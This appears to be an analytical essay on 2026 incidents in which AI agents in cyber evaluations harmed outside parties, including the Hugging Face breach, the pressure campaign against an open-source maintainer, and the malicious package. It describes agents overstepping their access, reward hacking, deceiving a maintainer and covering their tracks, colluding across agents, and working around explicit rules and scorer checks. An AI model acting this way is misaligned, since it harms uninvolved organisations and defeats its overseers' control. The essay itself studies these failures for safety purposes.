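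According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials and copied some private data into public repositories. According to Fortune (2026), an employee who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The main harms were exposed private information and the work of repair. With the same access, an agent that wanted to destroy data could presumably have done much more damage.

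The agents carried out a long chain of steps. They worked together for about three days, then took less than 13 hours to get from one server to administrator access across several groups of machines. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, to learn how the test was scored and tell the rest. This is the clearest sign of planning in any of the incidents, because these agents accepted an immediate loss so that others could gain later.

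The number of agents also mattered. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a very long run. These agents did more harm because they could divide the work, which is different from copies of a program failing together because they share a flaw.

The attack on Hugging Face was also based on a mistake. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how this check worked. OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack.

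A more accurate world model would therefore have prevented this side effect, although not the reward hacking. But it would have done so only because the attack was useless to the agents. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet over 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began quickly joined in. If the check had existed, better prediction might only have helped them defeat it.

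### Two models in the same test

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the two models are comparable in scale, but that it trained the internal one for persistence and for working with other agents. Persistence may explain the split, but the percentages are shares of the attackers, not the rate at which each model's agents joined. If OpenAI launched 19 times as many agents on the internal model as on Sol, agents on both models were equally likely to join.

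Agents running on the internal model developed the main line of attack. One Sol agent reproduced part of it and obtained limited data, but failed when it tried to extend its access. Another Sol agent used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Sol could contribute to a large breach once other agents had found a way in, but there is no evidence that it would have got as far by itself.

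OpenAI's review of one training run behind the internal model found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training, while its more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents should have kept separate, rose sharply. This is more direct evidence that a model's misbehaviour can become more severe without becoming more common. Attempts to probe infrastructure outside the task also became more frequent.

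Training is a more likely cause than longer planning. In some training tasks the intended tools didn't work, and agents earned reward for finding another way in, which reinforced the habit. An agent can learn such a habit one successful task at a time, and may go on to take worse shortcuts. OpenAI also measured these trends after it knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

OpenAI could have stopped the activity earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, heavy traffic from agents knocked out an internal service that they had taken over. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes these events as warning signs that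 the company missed or failed to act on. Closer supervision of the same agents might well have prevented the breach.

Some details of this account are uncertain. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to a period ending on 13 July, so it did not cover the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. They found errors in its work and warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated or described the agents' motives too charitably.

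### AISI's tests with open internet access

In AISI's July tests, agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the number of runs for the two models that took unsanctioned actions, so readers can calculate rates.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
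|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21 percent of its runs and Sol in 3 percent. AISI gave all the models internet access, so access alone can't explain the difference. But the runs were not independent, which weakens the comparison. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Even if the other models' runs were independent, a result of zero in 44 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent.

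In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Most of these steps were useful only to prepare for a later one, so this case involved planning as well as persistence.

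The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. The incident's severity depended as much on the maintainer's judgement as on the agent's ability, because a less careful reviewer could have let the same plan affect everyone who installed the software.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

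OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that models had broken into three real organisations across six runs. In each case the model had to find secret information in a fictional network. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open.

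- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it remained for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used to go further.
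- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so a considerably weaker model might have carried out the first and third attacks with the same connection. The second took more persistence and planning. To publish the package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. The model tried several ways of getting money for a number and failed, then went back a step and found an email provider that didn't require one. An agent that lost track of its purpose at any of these points would not have published the package.

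Anthropic missed a fourth incident in its first search. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that it began during a test in January, when Claude Opus 4.6 mistakenly made its own target unreachable. The model detected that the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine, collected credentials and changed settings until it had used up its budget. A working stop command would probably have prevented the break-in. The original mistake fits the incoherence explanation, but the break-in was sustained and directed at the target.

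Anthropic considers the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had reason to think everything they encountered was simulated. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also blames the misconfiguration, but classes the event as an AI malfunction. The models worked competently towards their objective, so the harm to the three organisations was a side effect rather than a malfunction. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic described the behaviour more severely, saying that its models had taken harmful actions over long sequences and that their reasoning had been biased, although it did not regard this as a new kind of misalignment.

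Much also depended on what each model did with a correct prediction. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Better knowledge of its situation might have stopped it, as it stopped the internal research model. Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was real and continued. Anthropic notes that the most recent of the three models behaved best, but cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

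### Accidents that need little planning

A single command can also cause permanent damage. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) gave six models access to more than 18,000 software tools in a simulated company, most of them for managing Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. During the Azure tasks, GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine (a computer that exists only as software) and could not undo the deletion. Planning further ahead would have helped only if the model had foreseen the loss and taken it into account when deciding what to do.

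A weaker model might not have made the same mistake, because even a one-step accident takes some competence. To delete the wrong machine, for example, a model must be able to find the delete command. On ten simple Azure tasks, such as deleting a named resource, GPT-5 succeeded nine times and the smaller GPT-5-mini only twice. The competence required is low, though, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 also passed nine of the ten tasks.

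The deletion did little harm because the researchers used cheap cloud resources and had scripts to set up each task again. The severity here depended almost entirely on access and backups.

Side effects have also occurred in ordinary use. Anadolu reports that an Australian man used an agent to get a place in a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent reportedly hacked the gym's booking system, reserved a place further ahead than the rules allowed and cancelled another customer's reservation. The damage was minor and easy to reverse, but it happened outside any test and affected someone who had not agreed to take part. A model without the skill to break into the system would probably have reported that the class was full. Hacking skill is different from foresight, and a model can have either without much of the other.

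### Impossible tasks, open access and literal instructions

Impossible tasks seem to have triggered much of the misbehaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks are 22 percent of the total but made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Opus 4.6 broke into an outside machine only after its task had become impossible.

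An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for another way, but it doesn't explain how far the agent goes. OpenAI's earlier models stopped when they met an obstacle. AISI's agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The danger seems to come from combining an impossible task with a model that rarely gives up. Developers can remove some impossible tasks from their tests, but people will ask agents for things that turn out to be impossible.

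AISI's and Anthropic's agents used connections that people had left open, so closing those connections would have stopped them, at least for a time. OpenAI's agents got past barriers meant to contain them, so their access depended partly on their own ability.

OpenAI also has evidence that a model's behavior can depend heavily on the conditions in which it runs. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI tested how readily a model would compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. When the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for its commercial coding agent, this tendency fell to less than one percent of its previous level. No experiment on the incidents has varied planning ability and found an effect of that size. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the change included instructions to stay within bounds as well as different software, so the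 result doesn't isolate the effect of access.

The same investigation found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. A larger budget lets an agent think more before it acts, but it also lets the agent keep working after the permitted methods have failed and gives it more chances to discover the board. The result is therefore better evidence about persistence than about looking further ahead, and it doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that written reasoning made Mythos Preview less likely to take a destructive action.

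In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) offers another explanation. He calls the actions in AISI's tests "genie behavior", after the genie of folklore who grants a wish in a way the person didn't want. This description fits the Pilates booking well. It also fits Anthropic's tests, where the prompt didn't limit where to look for the secret information, and AISI's, where nobody told the agents not to deceive people.

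The comparison works less well when the instructions were explicit. OpenAI told one model to post its results only on Slack and told the ExploitGym agents to use only the specified flaw. An agent that read these instructions literally would have obeyed them. The ExploitGym agents discussed the restriction at length and then worked hard to get around it. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented some of the other incidents, but these agents understood the rule and gave more weight to a passing score.

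John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, also sees these incidents as cases of an AI pursuing its objective in a way its operator didn't intend. But he told Anadolu that people shouldn't treat every one as evidence of "rogue AI". He is sceptical of the companies' accounts because the companies have an interest in exaggerating what their systems can do, to attract investment and influence regulation. Schneier replies that similar behaviour has since appeared in other organisations' tests, which makes it harder to dismiss as publicity.

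Schneier has the better argument about whether the behaviour is real. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and it admits its own mistakes in the report. Thickstun's caution is more useful for judging how impressive the agents were. Anthropic says its models relied on basic techniques, and the Hugging Face agents spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist.

### Why the number of disclosures is not a trend

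Most of the disclosures came within a few weeks because companies and testers had started looking for incidents. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its records two days later. In early August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported further cases from two testing organisations. The next day, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems in a test. OpenAI was still conducting its wider review when Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another on ten more websites, including a teacher's chemistry site.

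The order in which these events became public is not the order in which they happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester discovered it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside machine | January | August |
| Earliest of Anthropic's other breaches | April | 24 July |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July |
| Mythos 5 targets an open-source project | 25 to 28 July | 28 July |

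How long the side effects went unnoticed depended more on monitoring than on the agent's ability. The oldest model in the table went unnoticed for the longest, about seven months, but not because it was especially good at hiding. Anthropic's first search had missed the relevant records. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations in the other breaches, and neither had detected anything.

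The number of reported incidents can rise just because companies search more. If agents caused ten incidents a month and companies went from noticing one in ten to noticing half, the monthly count would rise from one to five. A rate is more informative than a count, and the six runs that Anthropic first found amount to about one run in 23,500, but the fourth incident shows that this rate was too low. It also covers only cybersecurity tests, where attacking a target is the task, so it is weak evidence of how often agents cause such incidents in ordinary work.

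Records of severity are even less developed. The OECD's incident monitor distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could, but this distinction doesn't measure how bad either is. AISI assessed each of its 19 actions for its potential to cause real harm, and OpenAI prioritises cases for review by their severity and effect on outsiders. The two organisations made these judgements separately and for different purposes, so the judgements don't show whether publishing a malicious package that ran on 15 systems was worse than copying four private code repositories.

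OpenAI told ITPro that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting misalignment and that it was developing its own framework. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. The logs would also need to record what access the agent had, how many steps it took, and what other models did on the same task to help settle whether planning makes side effects worse.
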